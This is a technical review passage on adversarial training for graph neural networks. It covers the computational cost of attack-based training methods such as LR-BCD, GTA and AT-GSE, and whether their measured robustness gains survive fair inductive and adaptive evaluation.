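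These limits apply to attacks, not to adversarial training, which has a different workload. The benchmark attacks one node at a time. Each split has 50 target nodes and three runs, so an attack must produce 150 altered graphs for each budget. The poisoning tests also require retraining the model on each graph. An attack that averages more than 48 minutes per target, including retraining, would exceed 120 hours at a single budget.

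Attacking each node separately would make adversarial training impractical, because every epoch would need one search per node. PR-BCD and LR-BCD instead search for one set of changes that harms many nodes together. Gosch and colleagues note that earlier work had no joint attack with local limits, so it attacked nodes one after another, which they call naive and expensive.

Ngo and colleagues write that limited hardware was not the bottleneck, since they had several graphics cards with 44 GB each. This is doubtful for an attack that stores every pair of nodes, because the 57 GB needed for OGB-arXiv would not fit on one of those cards. The benchmark shows that many attacks do not scale to this graph, but time may not be the reason in every case.

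### Hyperparameter search multiplies the cost

The cost of one run understates the cost of developing a model, because researchers usually train many versions with different settings, such as the learning rate or the number of layers, and keep the one that does best on the validation nodes. Ngo and colleagues tried 2,187 combinations for a GCN on each split. About 340,000 of their training runs, more than three quarters of the total, went into choosing settings. (Their published figure of 354,501 is too high because it adds in the 14,151 combinations themselves.)

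None of the nine defences in that benchmark is adversarial training. Tuning an adversarially trained model as thoroughly on OGB-arXiv, with 2,187 runs of up to 8.3 hours each, could take about two years on one card. Adversarial training also has its own settings, including the attack budget, the number of steps and the choice between global and local limits.

Gosch and colleagues avoid most of this by fixing the learning rate, layer sizes and other main settings in advance. Their comparison on Citeseer still requires 30 adversarial training runs at a single training budget, because it covers five types of network, two training attacks and three data splits.

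Feature methods have the same problem on a smaller scale. GraphAT adds three settings: the weight of the penalty, the size of the perturbation and the number of neighbours to compare. Trying five values of each in every combination would take 125 runs. Feng and colleagues argue that these settings add negligible overhead, after experiments in which they tuned only the size of the perturbation. Trying five values of that setting alone would take five runs, which is little computation for GraphAT but would still be noticeable for a method with 41 passes per epoch.

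### Measured slowdowns and general claims

Papers often call adversarial training expensive without saying which kind they mean. The measured slowdowns for methods that perturb features or hidden values are modest. On Cora, BVAT and LAT made an epoch 1.1 to 2.9 times as long. SAT adds one set of perturbation gradients and two forward passes to each update. Li and colleagues call this overhead acceptable, which is reasonable given how few passes it adds, especially since compressing the graph saves time and memory. For edge attacks, the evidence is mostly pass counts and absolute times.

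Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, make the common claim that robust training, in which they include both edge attacks and SAT, often leads to "substantial computational overhead". They cite a survey for this and do not time any adversarial training themselves. The claim is too broad because it does not distinguish between a method with 41 gradient passes per epoch and one with a few extra passes.

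For edge attacks, though, their own timings help support it. Their defence, PRAETORIAN, looks for the triggers of backdoor attacks and then retrains the model without them. On OGB-arXiv, the whole process took 27 minutes. Nearly all of that was detection, which a faster version cut to 5% of its original time. Adversarial training with LR-BCD stops only after 200 epochs without improvement, and those epochs alone would take 33 minutes. The two defences address different attacks and ran on different hardware, so their times can be compared only by order of magnitude.

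## How can the cost be cut, and what is given up?

The computation needed for adversarial training on edges depends on the number of attack steps (T) in each search, the computation per pass and the number of training epochs. A method can lower any of these or skip the search. Lowering T saves the most computation. The table gives estimates of the effect on LR-BCD training on OGB-arXiv, assuming that every pass takes the 0.24 seconds implied by Gosch and colleagues' timing.

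| Change to the 20-step procedure | Passes per epoch | Time for 3,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 8.3 hours |
| Attack the validation nodes only every tenth epoch | 23 on average | 4.7 hours |
| Five attack steps | 11 | 2.2 hours |
| One attack step | 3 | 37 minutes |

Attacking the validation nodes less often is probably the safest way to reduce computation, because the model still trains on the same attacked graphs. The only drawback is a less precise choice of which epoch's weights to keep. Reducing the number of attack steps is riskier.

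### One attack step instead of twenty

A single-step attack computes one gradient and uses the whole budget on the changes that look most damaging. Image researchers call this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training with it can cause "catastrophic overfitting", in which a model suddenly becomes vulnerable to multi-step attacks (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022, *Make Some Noise*). In *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack fell to almost zero after 19 epochs of single-step training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

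The failure is easy to miss because, according to *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), accuracy under the single-step attack rises rapidly while accuracy under PGD collapses. One explanation is that training distorts the loss surface until a single gradient no longer points towards the damaging changes. De Jorge and colleagues avoided the collapse by adding stronger random noise before the attack step and not clipping the result.

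It is unclear whether training on edges fails in the same way. *TrustGLM* (2025) used both FGSM and PGD to train language models that process graphs, so single-step training on edges is at least feasible. Gosch and colleagues used FGSM as a test attack on an adversarially trained GPRGNN. It was slightly stronger than PGD when the attacker could change as many edges as Cora contains, with accuracy of 80.6% under FGSM and 81.7% under PGD. But this model lost less than two points under any of the attacks, and testing with a single-step attack does not show whether single-step training works.

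A single-step attack will probably have trouble with edges too, because a single gradient cannot account for how changes interact. In the five-paper graph with a budget of two, the attack would use both changes on C, although one is enough. With more steps and a suitable loss, it can move on to other papers.

A compromise is to spread the search for each perturbation over several epochs. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* describes ATTA, a method for images that starts each attack from the previous epoch's perturbation. The 2019 version of PGD training on edges does the same. A few steps per epoch can then build up a strong attack if the old perturbation still harms the updated model.

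### Greedy search, with and without gradients

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Efficient and General Framework of Robust Training*, simplify each attack step by using whole edges throughout. Their greedy topology attack (GTA) computes a gradient for every pair of nodes, flips the n most promising pairs it has not already flipped, and repeats until the budget runs out. They tried values of n that gave between 5 and 100 rounds and settled on one that gives about 20.

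GTA needs about as many gradient passes as the LR-BCD attack does in training. It skips PGD's projection, bisection and random draws, but its memory use still grows with the square of the number of nodes.

A second version, ZO-GTA, needs no gradients. It flips n random pairs, runs the network forward and keeps the flips only if the loss rises. The table gives misclassification rates for an ordinary GCN when each attack may change 5% of the edges.

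| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% | 16.9% |
| DICE (random changes guided by labels) | 18.9% | 29.8% | 17.4% |
| ZO-GTA | 24.9% | 33.1% | 18.8% |
| GTA | 25.8% | 35.2% | 19.3% |
| PGD | 28.0% | 36.0% | not feasible |

Checking the loss makes random changes far more harmful. On Cora, ZO-GTA raised the error by 6.7 points, compared with 0.7 for DICE.

Xu, Liu and colleagues then trained GCNs on Cora for 1,000 iterations with either GTA or PGD. When attacked with PGD, the GTA-trained model misclassified 22.7% of test nodes and the PGD-trained model 22.0%. When attacked with GTA, they misclassified 20.4% and 20.8% respectively. Clean error was about 18% for both, the same as for ordinary training. Training with GTA, the simpler attack, therefore gave up almost no robustness in this test, which covered only one small graph.

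The size of the saving is less certain, because the paper times the attacks and not the training. One GTA attack on Citeseer took 36 seconds and one ZO-GTA attack took 21 seconds, and the paper reports that both are much faster than PGD. Its claim that greedy training suits "massive" graphs also goes beyond the evidence, since the largest graph tested was Pubmed.

### AT-GSE: approximating the adjacency matrix

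Liu and colleagues changed the attack in a way that made each step more expensive, then used approximations to bring the cost down. Their method, AT-GSE, works with the singular values of the adjacency matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The graph subspace energy (GSE) is the sum of a chosen range of them:

GSE(A, β₁, β₂) = Σ σ_i(A), for i from β₁n to β₂n

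σ₁ is the largest singular value, n is the number of nodes, and β₁ and β₂ set the range. Liu and colleagues found that this sum rose on Cora and Citeseer as attacks changed more edges. Their simulated attack therefore maximises the network's loss plus γ × GSE, where γ weights the energy term.

The energy depends only on the edges, not on the papers' words or labels. In the five-paper graph, adding C–E causes an error, while adding A–C lowers the loss. The table shows how the two additions affect the energy.

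| Graph | Sum of all singular values | Sum of the second and third |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.83 | 2.41 |
| C–E added | 5.46 | 2.73 |
| A–C added | 6.00 | 2.00 |

Using the full sum makes the helpful edge look like the stronger attack, while using the narrower range puts the two in the correct order. A defender must therefore tune β₁ and β₂ for each graph, which adds to the work of choosing settings.

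After a warm-up on the clean graph, each attack step works as follows:

1. Move the adjacency matrix along the gradient of the network's loss.
2. Split the matrix into singular values and vectors by singular value decomposition (SVD).
3. Keep the k₁ largest values unchanged, add a constant α to the values from k₁ + 1 to k₂, and discard the rest.
4. Multiply the parts back together.

Training then updates the weights once on the resulting graph. As in LR-BCD training, a second attack on the validation graph helps choose which weights to keep. For a budget of Δ matrix entries, Liu and colleagues suggest an α of at most √(Δ/n), which is 0.44 when the budget is 5% of the edges in Cora. Their pseudo-code never converts the matrix back to whole edges, so the model trains on a dense matrix of fractions.

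The exact SVD is the bottleneck, and Liu and colleagues offer two substitutes. Randomised SVD compresses the adjacency matrix by multiplying it by k₂ + 5 random vectors, then decomposes the much smaller result. The Nyström method picks k random columns, C, and the small block W where they cross the matching rows. It approximates the whole matrix by α C W⁺ Cᵀ, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W and α is a scaling factor. The usual error guarantee assumes that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, which is not true of an adjacency matrix.

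On a random graph with 1,000 nodes, an epoch took 3.9 seconds with exact SVD, 0.1 seconds with randomised SVD and 0.05 seconds with Nyström. Because the time for an exact SVD grows with the cube of the number of nodes, the exact version would need about eight hours per epoch on Pubmed. On a 40 GB card, the exact version ran out of memory on Pubmed, while the Nyström version fitted.

These timings compare AT-GSE only with itself. Liu and colleagues trained models with PR-BCD and LR-BCD for their accuracy tests but did not publish the times, so AT-GSE may not be faster than those methods. It also may not scale as well, because if the software builds the full approximate matrix, that matrix alone would need 115 GB for OGB-arXiv.

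The accuracy tests used the same inductive setup as Gosch and colleagues, with ten runs per model. The table gives results for GPRGNN on three citation networks. Each pair of figures shows accuracy under LR-BCD first and PR-BCD second. RndGSE is a simpler variant that draws random graphs within the budget and trains on the one with the highest energy.

| Graph and training | Clean | 5% of edges | 10% of edges | 25% of edges |
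|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, ordinary | 80.4 | 77.9 / 74.8 | 74.7 / 71.5 | 65.9 / 65.6 |
| Cora, LR-BCD | 81.3 | 78.7 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 74.6 | 69.6 / 67.6 |
| Cora, PR-BCD | 81.0 | 80.1 / 77.0 | 78.1 / 73.9 | 67.7 / 63.1 |
| Cora, RndGSE | 80.8 | 79.8 / 77.5 | 77.5 / 74.6 | 73.3 / 70.3 |
| Cora, AT-GSE exact | 83.4 | 81.9 / 78.7 | 78.9 / 77.0 | 73.4 / 72.5 |
| Cora, AT-GSE randomised | 85.4 | 83.9 / 79.0 | 82.3 / 75.6 | 73.6 / 73.5 |
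| Cora, AT-GSE Nyström | 84.7 | 81.4 / 81.4 | 79.9 / 80.0 | 73.2 / 76.3 |
| Citeseer, ordinary | 74.4 | 65.3 / 69.9 | 64.0 / 66.2 | 58.1 / 61.2 |
| Citeseer, LR-BCD | 74.4 | 73.0 / 71.1 | 68.8 / 67.8 | 65.4 / 62.9 |
| Citeseer, PR-BCD | 73.6 | 72.2 / 69.0 | 68.5 / 66.1 | 66.0 / 60.9 |
| Citeseer, RndGSE | 75.1 | 68.3 / 73.7 | 67.9 / 72.7 | 65.1 / 71.6 |
| Citeseer, AT-GSE exact | 76.5 | 74.8 / 73.7 | 74.5 / 72.8 | 70.3 / 68.1 |
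| Citeseer, AT-GSE randomised | 77.6 | 73.4 / 73.8 | 72.2 / 73.4 | 69.7 / 71.1 |
| Citeseer, AT-GSE Nyström | 76.7 | 74.0 / 75.0 | 71.9 / 74.1 | 68.6 / 73.1 |
| Cora-ML, ordinary | 81.4 | 75.1 / 71.6 | 70.7 / 67.5 | 63.7 / 60.4 |
| Cora-ML, LR-BCD | 81.4 | 78.3 / 76.1 | 75.5 / 71.8 | 68.9 / 63.7 |
| Cora-ML, PR-BCD | 81.0 | 77.2 / 76.1 | 73.5 / 71.4 | 67.6 / 62.4 |
| Cora-ML, AT-GSE exact | 82.5 | 78.4 / 76.5 | 74.9 / 73.8 | 69.3 / 69.2 |
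| Cora-ML, AT-GSE randomised | 86.2 | 82.6 / 78.3 | 79.1 / 77.3 | 70.1 / 68.8 |
| Cora-ML, AT-GSE Nyström | 85.3 | 82.4 / 79.5 | 78.3 / 77.5 | 72.8 / 73.8 |

Approximation did not reduce robustness here. The two faster versions beat the exact one in 26 of the 36 comparisons under attack, although Liu and colleagues write that approximation slightly reduces robustness. This suggests that the gains do not come from finding the worst-case graph more accurately. The RndGSE results also suggest this, because RndGSE chooses its graphs without using the model, yet on Cora it matched or beat LR-BCD training under every attack.

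The next table covers the other four graphs. WikiCS is a network of Wikipedia pages about computer science. The two SBM graphs are synthetic, with about 980 nodes each, and differ in whether edges tend to join nodes of the same class. The model is a GCN on the homophilic SBM graph and GPRGNN on the other three. AT-GSE uses Nyström on Pubmed and WikiCS.

| Graph and training | Clean | 5% of edges | 10% of edges | 25% of edges |
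|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed, ordinary | 74.5 | 70.7 / 73.6 | 68.2 / 69.9 | 63.6 / 64.7 |
| Pubmed, LR-BCD | 75.6 | 72.7 / 71.3 | 71.5 / 68.1 | 69.3 / 62.5 |
| Pubmed, PR-BCD | 75.7 | 73.2 / 74.1 | 71.1 / 70.5 | 68.2 / 64.5 |
| Pubmed, AT-GSE | 79.2 | 75.4 / 74.2 | 72.7 / 70.9 | 69.3 / 66.3 |
| WikiCS, ordinary | 72.7 | 60.3 / 62.2 | 57.0 / 58.4 | 53.1 / 53.1 |
| WikiCS, LR-BCD | 73.9 | 64.4 / 67.4 | 63.1 / 66.1 | 61.9 / 63.4 |
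| WikiCS, PR-BCD | 76.0 | 66.8 / 68.0 | 64.2 / 65.9 | 61.4 / 61.9 |
| WikiCS, AT-GSE | 78.6 | 67.6 / 69.4 | 64.7 / 66.7 | 61.5 / 61.5 |
| SBM homophilic, ordinary | 86.5 | 80.2 / 80.6 | 77.5 / 78.5 | 63.7 / 70.8 |
| SBM homophilic, LR-BCD | 86.8 | 81.7 / 84.1 | 79.4 / 82.8 | 68.6 / 80.3 |
| SBM homophilic, PR-BCD | 86.9 | 84.6 / 85.4 | 81.1 / 84.3 | 71.6 / 82.1 |
| SBM homophilic, AT-GSE | 88.9 | 85.0 / 86.1 | 81.7 / 85.3 | 70.0 / 83.1 |
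| SBM heterophilic, ordinary | 61.5 | 59.6 / 61.0 | 59.3 / 61.0 | 56.9 / 59.7 |
| SBM heterophilic, LR-BCD | 82.7 | 82.6 / 79.5 | 76.0 / 71.7 | 65.7 / 68.8 |
| SBM heterophilic, PR-BCD | 86.3 | 84.6 / 81.7 | 75.2 / 79.4 | 62.1 / 74.4 |
| SBM heterophilic, AT-GSE | 90.4 | 87.9 / 84.8 | 79.5 / 81.2 | 66.4 / 75.9 |

On Pubmed and WikiCS, the lead under attack over LR-BCD and PR-BCD training is mostly below two points. On WikiCS it disappears at the largest budget.

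Some of the gains in clean accuracy depend on which baseline Liu and colleagues use. The table above lists an ordinary GPRGNN at 74.4% clean accuracy on Citeseer, so exact AT-GSE adds 2.1 points, or four to five more papers classified correctly in a test set of about 211. Another table in the same paper lists the ordinary model at 63.6%, which would make the gain 13 points. Several entries also have a standard deviation of zero over ten runs. This suggests that the runs shared one split of the data, in which case the error margins don't include the variation between splits.

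### Training on a bound instead of an attack

In *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) avoid searching for attacks. For each node, they compute an upper bound on the damage any permitted attack could do, then train the network to keep that bound small. Their method covers attacks that change the words in papers, up to Q words in total across a paper and those within two citations of it, with a further limit for each paper.

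The margin is the score of a paper's class minus the score of a rival class. If the margin stays above zero under every permitted change, no attack can switch the prediction to that rival. Finding the lowest margin exactly is hard, partly because the network replaces negative values with zero. The method therefore lets each hidden value lie anywhere in a small region around its true value. For example, if an attacker can push an input anywhere between −1 and 3, an input of 0 may produce any output from 0 to 0.75 instead of exactly 0.

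This turns the problem into a linear program whose minimum is never higher than the true one. Any valid solution of a related problem, the dual, gives a lower limit on the margin, and a formula supplies one such solution directly, so the training procedure does not solve the linear program. The computation takes roughly as long as K forward passes on the node's neighbourhood, where K is the number of classes.

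Training adds a penalty to the usual loss:

Σ_{k ≠ y} max( 0, M − m_k )

Here y is the node's class and m_k is the guaranteed margin over class k. The target M is 2.20 for labelled nodes and 0.41 for unlabelled nodes, where y is the predicted class. A guaranteed margin of 1.5 therefore adds 0.70 to the loss at a labelled node and nothing at an unlabelled one. The lower target keeps the network from becoming overconfident in predicted classes that may be wrong.

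The table shows the share of nodes with a guarantee against 12 changed words, and accuracy on unlabelled nodes.

| Dataset | Guaranteed, ordinary | Guaranteed, robust training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 17% | 76% | 67% | 68% |
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83% | 83% |
| Pubmed | 15% | 63% | 86% | 86% |

Training for a larger budget slightly lowers accuracy. On Citeseer, raising the budget Q from 12 to 48 lowered accuracy on unlabelled nodes from 68% to 66%.

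The guarantee for a model trained this way cannot be an artifact of a weak attack, which is a clear advantage over single-step training. The main sacrifice is that the guarantee does not cover changed edges. If edges could vary too, the network would multiply unknown edges by unknown hidden values, and the program would no longer be linear.

Zügner and Günnemann give no training times. The computation should be light with three to seven classes, but with the 40 classes in OGB-arXiv it would need about as many passes per node as two 20-step attacks. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) computes such limits another way, using polyhedra to enclose the values a network can produce. Its limits are differentiable, so they can also be used in training.

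### Preparing attacks in advance

A defender who knows what kind of change to expect can use a simple rule to generate attacks without using the model. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems that detect malicious traffic in a company's network. Each node is an endpoint of a connection, and each edge is a flow of traffic that the model must classify as benign or malicious. An attacker who controls one machine can hide by opening extra, harmless-looking connections.

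Training begins with 100 epochs on clean data. Over the next 100 epochs, the method copies benign flows and moves both ends of each copy to nodes with very few connections, increasing the number of altered flows every 20 epochs. Each copy keeps the flow's other details, such as its duration and size, so the examples remain realistic. In effect, the method adds random noise designed to resemble a particular attack. T is effectively zero, and the only extra work in each epoch comes from the added edges.

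Galli and colleagues tested one detector for each of 13 threats from two public datasets. Their attacks added as many as 20 benign or malicious flows from compromised machines to random ones, or as many as 1,000 new nodes. Hardening helped most against the Menti botnet, raising the average detection rate under added benign flows from 2.7% to 92.6%. Gains were this clear for only five of the 13 threats, and no hardened detector caught everything.

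On clean data, the hardened detectors found slightly more malicious traffic but also raised more false alarms.

| Dataset | F1 score | Precision | Share of malicious flows detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | 0.959 → 0.962 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.940 → 0.953 |
| TON-IoT | 0.994 → 0.995 | 0.995 → 0.993 | 0.992 → 0.997 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and the F1 score combines precision with the share of malicious flows detected. The change was larger for the Virut botnet than on average, with precision falling from 0.979 to 0.947. The hardened detector would catch about 200 more of the 6,469 malicious flows in the test set, but false alarms would rise from roughly 130 to 340.

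The test attacks resemble the training examples and hit random targets, without using any knowledge of the model. An attacker who knew about the defence might do better by avoiding the patterns used in training. Galli and colleagues call their method efficient, which is plausible, but they publish no training times.

### Training times on equal hardware

The clearest recent timing comes from *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, which introduces CoLAT, a defence against falsified labels. CoLAT uses a second network to find labels that fit badly with their neighbours. In each epoch it changes the k worst-fitting labels to whichever class raises the classifier's loss most. On a co-authorship graph of 34,493 physicists, CoLAT trained in 7.67 seconds and an ordinary GCN in 4.23 seconds on the same type of graphics card. They used almost the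 same amount of memory, 2.77 and 2.76 GB respectively.

A slowdown of 1.8 times is far below the estimate for edge attacks, but there are also far fewer label changes to search. With 100 labelled nodes and five classes, there are 400 ways to change a single label, compared with about 595 million pairs of nodes where an edge could change.

CoLAT also tests two ways to save more time. On OGB-arXiv, updating the second network only once every 5, 10 or 20 steps shortened training and still gave much better results than ordinary training. Filtering the labels once before training worked less well. With 20% of the labels in Cora-ML falsified, the one-off filter gained 1 or 8 points over ordinary training, depending on the attack, while repeated attacks gained 13 or 26. CoLAT lowers clean accuracy on some graphs where neighbours often differ in class. On Amazon-ratings, a network of products, clean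 accuracy fell from 44.1% to 38.9%.

None of the papers discussed here compares the running times of single-step, greedy, AT-GSE and LR-BCD training for edge attacks on the same machine. Tests against attackers who know the defence are also scarce. CoLAT was not tested against such attackers, and Ngo and colleagues left fully adaptive attacks out of their 2026 benchmark. Computation is again one obstacle. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) excluded adversarial training partly because an adaptive poisoning attack would have to work through the many simulated attacks inside each training run.

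## How much robustness does adversarial training buy when it is measured fairly?

On four citation networks, adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy under a heavy attack by 2 to 18 percentage points beyond what self-training alone achieved. Gosch and colleagues measured this on test papers withheld from training, with attacks aimed at the trained model itself. For a GCN, the extra gain was close to zero, and on OGB-arXiv one form of adversarial training made GPRGNN more vulnerable to attack. Earlier studies also reported gains, but they gave the model access to the test papers during training.

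### A model can win by memorising the graph

All eight earlier works that Gosch and colleagues list used the transductive setting, where the test graph differs from the training graph only by the attacker's changes. In this setting, a model could store the clean graph and use that copy for every prediction, whatever graph it receives at test time.

In the five-paper graph, the stored edges would be A–B, B–C and D–E. If an attacker adds C–E, the model discards the new edge and still classifies C as biology.

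Gosch and colleagues state this as two propositions. In Proposition 1, they add such a memory to any GNN. Its predictions on the clean graph stay the same, so its clean error does not change. It also makes these same predictions on every attacked graph, so its error under attack equals its clean error and it is perfectly robust.

Proposition 2 shows that this trick also solves the min-max problem of adversarial training:

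1. An attacker is free to change nothing, so a model's worst-case error is at least as high as its clean error.
2. No choice of weights can therefore bring the worst-case error below the lowest clean error that any weights achieve.
3. Suppose that ordinary training finds the weights with this lowest clean error. Add the memory to that model.
4. Its worst-case error now equals its clean error, which is the lowest value that step 2 allows.

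The best possible solution thus needs no simulated attacks. But it is useless in practice, because a defender with a trustworthy copy of the graph has no reason to use the altered one. A test on which this solution gets a perfect score cannot show whether a defence works.

Relying on the stored graph fails in the inductive setting because that graph has no entry for a new paper. Some of the new paper's citations may be false, and the model has to classify the paper using the graph that the attacker has altered.

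### Self-training produced most of the earlier gains

Self-training lets a network memorise in this way without any explicit storage. In the transductive setting, the first model predicts the test papers' labels from their clean citations, and the second model trains on those predictions. The second model can learn to connect each test paper's words with its predicted label. It then barely depends on the citations, which are all the attacker can change.

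Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora normally, with adversarial training, with self-training, and with both. The training attack was PGD on 10% of the edges, as in Xu and colleagues' 2019 work. Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone sometimes left the model less robust than normal training did. They found the same pattern with other types of network, with a 5% budget, and on Citeseer.

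Gosch and colleagues then trained GPRGNN against attacks that could change as many edges as the graph contains. Test attacks of the same size lowered its accuracy by at most 1.4 points on Cora, 0.9 on Cora-ML and 0.8 on Citeseer, while a GCN trained the same way lost accuracy quickly. A model that really uses citations should not stay this accurate when so many of them are changed, and the researchers conclude that GPRGNN had memorised which words go with which guessed label.

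### Why GPRGNN gains more than a GCN

GPRGNN first turns each paper's words into a score for every class, using an ordinary neural network that ignores edges. It then combines these scores H across the graph:

Z = γ₀H + γ₁LH + γ₂L²H + … + γ₁₀L¹⁰H

L is the degree-weighted adjacency matrix, so LᵏH brings in scores from papers up to k citations away. Softmax turns Z into probabilities. The eleven weights γ, which can be negative, are trained along with the model's other parameters. If γ₀ = 1 and the other weights are zero, the model does not use citations.

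A GCN has no such weights. Each layer combines a paper with its direct neighbours in proportions that depend only on how many edges each has. Training can change how a GCN processes the words, but it cannot make direct neighbours count less and more distant papers count more.

The five-paper graph shows why this matters. Suppose the model may also use a two-step total, the sum of the values of a paper's neighbours' neighbours (including the paper itself). The table gives the scores after an attacker has added the edge C–E. A positive score means biology, which is correct for A, B and C.

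| Paper | Own value | Neighbours' total | Two-step total | Score from own value and neighbours | Score from own value and two-step total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| D | −1 | −2 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| E | −2 | −1 | −3 | −3 | −5 |

The model gets C wrong when it uses direct neighbours, but it gets all five papers right with the two-step total, both on this graph and on the clean one. A is two steps from C through the real citation, D is two steps from C through the false one, and A's value of 2 outweighs D's −1. Ignoring the graph would not help, because C's own value is 0.

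GPRGNN changed in a similar way when trained with PR-BCD. On Citeseer, Cora, Cora-ML and Pubmed, the weights γ₀, γ₂ and to a lesser extent γ₄ stood out, while those for odd numbers of steps were close to zero. Gosch and colleagues point out that two steps can lead back to the starting paper, so these weights mostly carry the paper's own information.

### Robust accuracy on unseen papers

The next table gives accuracy in the inductive setting when the attacker can change a number of edges equal to 25% of the test papers' edges. Gosch and colleagues averaged each figure over three random splits, and the standard errors are mostly between 1 and 5 points. Adversarial training used a 20% budget and the same attack as the test, and always included self-training.

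| Graph and attack | GCN, ordinary | GPRGNN, ordinary | GPRGNN, self-training only | GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, LR-BCD | 45.3% | 50.8% | 63.7% | 70.1% |
| Cora, LR-BCD | 47.9% | 61.7% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| Cora-ML, LR-BCD | 48.5% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 74.4% |
| Pubmed, LR-BCD | 52.8% | 54.0% | 61.8% | 74.7% |
| Citeseer, PR-BCD | 38.0% | 45.9% | 57.6% | 64.3% |
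| Cora, PR-BCD | 44.1% | 52.0% | 60.8% | 66.3% |
| Cora-ML, PR-BCD | 38.0% | 46.6% | 54.9% | 69.0% |
| Pubmed, PR-BCD | 39.3% | 42.7% | 50.8% | 68.8% |

Gosch and colleagues highlight a 24.8-point gap between the first and last columns for Citeseer under LR-BCD. Only 6.4 of those points come from adversarial training, while 5.5 come from switching from a GCN to GPRGNN and 12.9 from self-training. Across the eight rows, self-training accounts for 31% to 71% of GPRGNN's improvement over ordinary training.

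The gain from self-training is legitimate here because the guessed labels belong to papers outside the test set. They give the model more training examples but no information about the test papers.

Adversarial training adds the least on Cora under LR-BCD, where its gain of 2.4 points is about the size of the standard errors. It adds the most on Pubmed. Smaller attacks do less damage, so it has less to prevent. At an attack budget of 10%, its contribution ranges from −0.2 points on Cora to 11.2 on Pubmed.

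For a GCN, the same calculation at the 25% budget gives a change of between −1.7 and 3.6 points. This supports the idea that a network needs adjustable weights for its neighbours in order to benefit from adversarial training. The results for GAT, which computes a separate weight for each neighbour from both nodes' features, also support it. On Cora-ML under LR-BCD, GAT reached 31.5% with self-training and 59.2% with adversarial training, but it started so low that this only brought it level with an adversarially trained GCN. ChebNetII, which also learns how to weight different distances but builds the sum from Chebyshev polynomials, gained 4 to 9 points on Citeseer and Cora-ML. It lost 1.7 points on Cora under LR-BCD, so adjustable weights don't guarantee a benefit.

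These results are less certain than they look in the table, for two reasons. Another table in the same paper lists 64.6% instead of 70.1% for what appears to be the same test of adversarially trained GPRGNN on Citeseer, so results from three splits can vary a good deal by chance. The comparison also lacks a baseline network that ignores edges but trains on the same guessed labels. Edge attacks could not lower that network's accuracy, so comparing it with GPRGNN would show how much of GPRGNN's robustness comes from making good use of the words.

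On three other graphs, Gosch and colleagues compare adversarially trained GPRGNN with the ordinary version but do not separate out the effect of self-training. At a budget of 25%, accuracy on WikiCS rose from 49.7% to 62.8% under LR-BCD and from 50.0% to 54.1% under PR-BCD. On a synthetic graph whose edges tend to join nodes of different classes, accuracy rose by 7.4 points under LR-BCD and 5.3 points under PR-BCD. On Squirrel, accuracy under PR-BCD rose from 15.3% to 28.9%, with a standard error of 9.1.

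### The weak results on OGB-arXiv

OGB-arXiv gives the cleanest test of adversarial training because every training paper has a label, so self-training has nothing to add. Adversarial training also does worst on this dataset. The table shows GPRGNN's accuracy under LR-BCD first and PR-BCD second, with a training budget of 5%.

| Training | 2% of edges | 5% of edges | 10% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
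| Ordinary | 60.7 / 61.0 | 54.6 / 54.0 | 52.3 / 50.3 |
| LR-BCD | 61.1 / 59.8 | 55.9 / 53.4 | 53.5 / 48.4 |
| PR-BCD | 60.6 / 59.6 | 55.5 / 52.0 | 52.7 / 44.4 |

Training with LR-BCD raised accuracy under LR-BCD by about one point and lowered it under PR-BCD. Training with PR-BCD lowered accuracy under PR-BCD itself. At a budget of 10%, accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 50.3% after ordinary training, with standard errors below one point.

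APPNP, which uses fixed weights for different distances, gained more from LR-BCD training than GPRGNN did, the reverse of what happened on the small graphs. At the 10% budget, its accuracy rose from 48.4% to 54.0% under LR-BCD and from 46.9% to 50.4% under PR-BCD.

Gosch and colleagues suggest that the graph's different structure is responsible, since attacks that change only 1% or 2% of its edges are already very effective. The short training attack may be another reason, because it covers so few of the graph's possible edges that the model may rarely train on the most harmful changes. That could explain the small gain, but not why accuracy fell below that of ordinary training.

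### Attacks designed for the defence

A fair test also needs an adaptive attack, which chooses which edges to change using full knowledge of the defended model, including its weights and any filters. Many studies of defences instead reuse edge changes chosen to attack a plain GCN.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* describes how to tailor attacks to a specific defence and tries them on seven popular defences. The main steps are to work out what the defence relies on, look for obvious weaknesses, and then follow the gradient of the defended model. If part of the defence blocks the gradient, the attacker replaces that part with a smoother substitute during the search, but tests the final attack on the full defence.

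One of the seven defences, SVD-GCN, keeps only the broad patterns in the adjacency matrix and discards fine detail, where the edges added by Nettack mostly show up. Gradients through this compression are unstable, so the adaptive attack avoids them by estimating how well each possible edge would survive the compression and favouring those that would. On Cora-ML, an evasion attack that changed 5% of the edges reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 9%. A first version of this attack took about three days to develop. The attack on Jaccard-GCN, a defence that deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, took half an hour.

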